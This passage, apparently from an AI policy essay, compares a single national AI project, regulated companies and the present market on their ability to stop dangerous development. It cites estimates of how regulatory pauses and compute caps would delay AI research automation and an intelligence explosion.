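| One national project | High, if its leaders want to stop | Mostly insiders | Very large, with no American alternative |
| A few companies under a common rule | High, if a regulator can detect cheating and block training | Rivals, evaluators and the regulator | Large if the regulator errs, usually smaller if one company does |
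| The present market | Low, since each company decides alone | Rivals and some evaluators | Potentially very large, since others can't stop a careless company |

Suppose any developer, including a single national project, has a 70% chance of recognizing a new danger. If three companies judge independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one recognizes the danger, but only a 34% chance that all three do. In the present market, all three would choose to stop only if each recognized the danger. Under a common rule, one company's warning could lead a regulator to stop everyone. The advantage over a single project would be smaller in practice, because companies share blind spots and a regulator can ignore a warning.

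In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block training and releases. He expects contested judgment calls and many problems, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

A rule binding all the companies could also use up the whole lead without a merger. In Lifland's model, a 60- to 90-day wait before using each new AI model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) by a year, more than twice the five-month lead on Epoch AI's scores. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many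 years, which no American arrangement could provide without an agreement with China.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project could be better if the government can't secure or regulate several. The government could probably secure several if it were willing to pay for it. Its ability to regulate them is more doubtful, since Congress has yet to pass even a law requiring AI testing.
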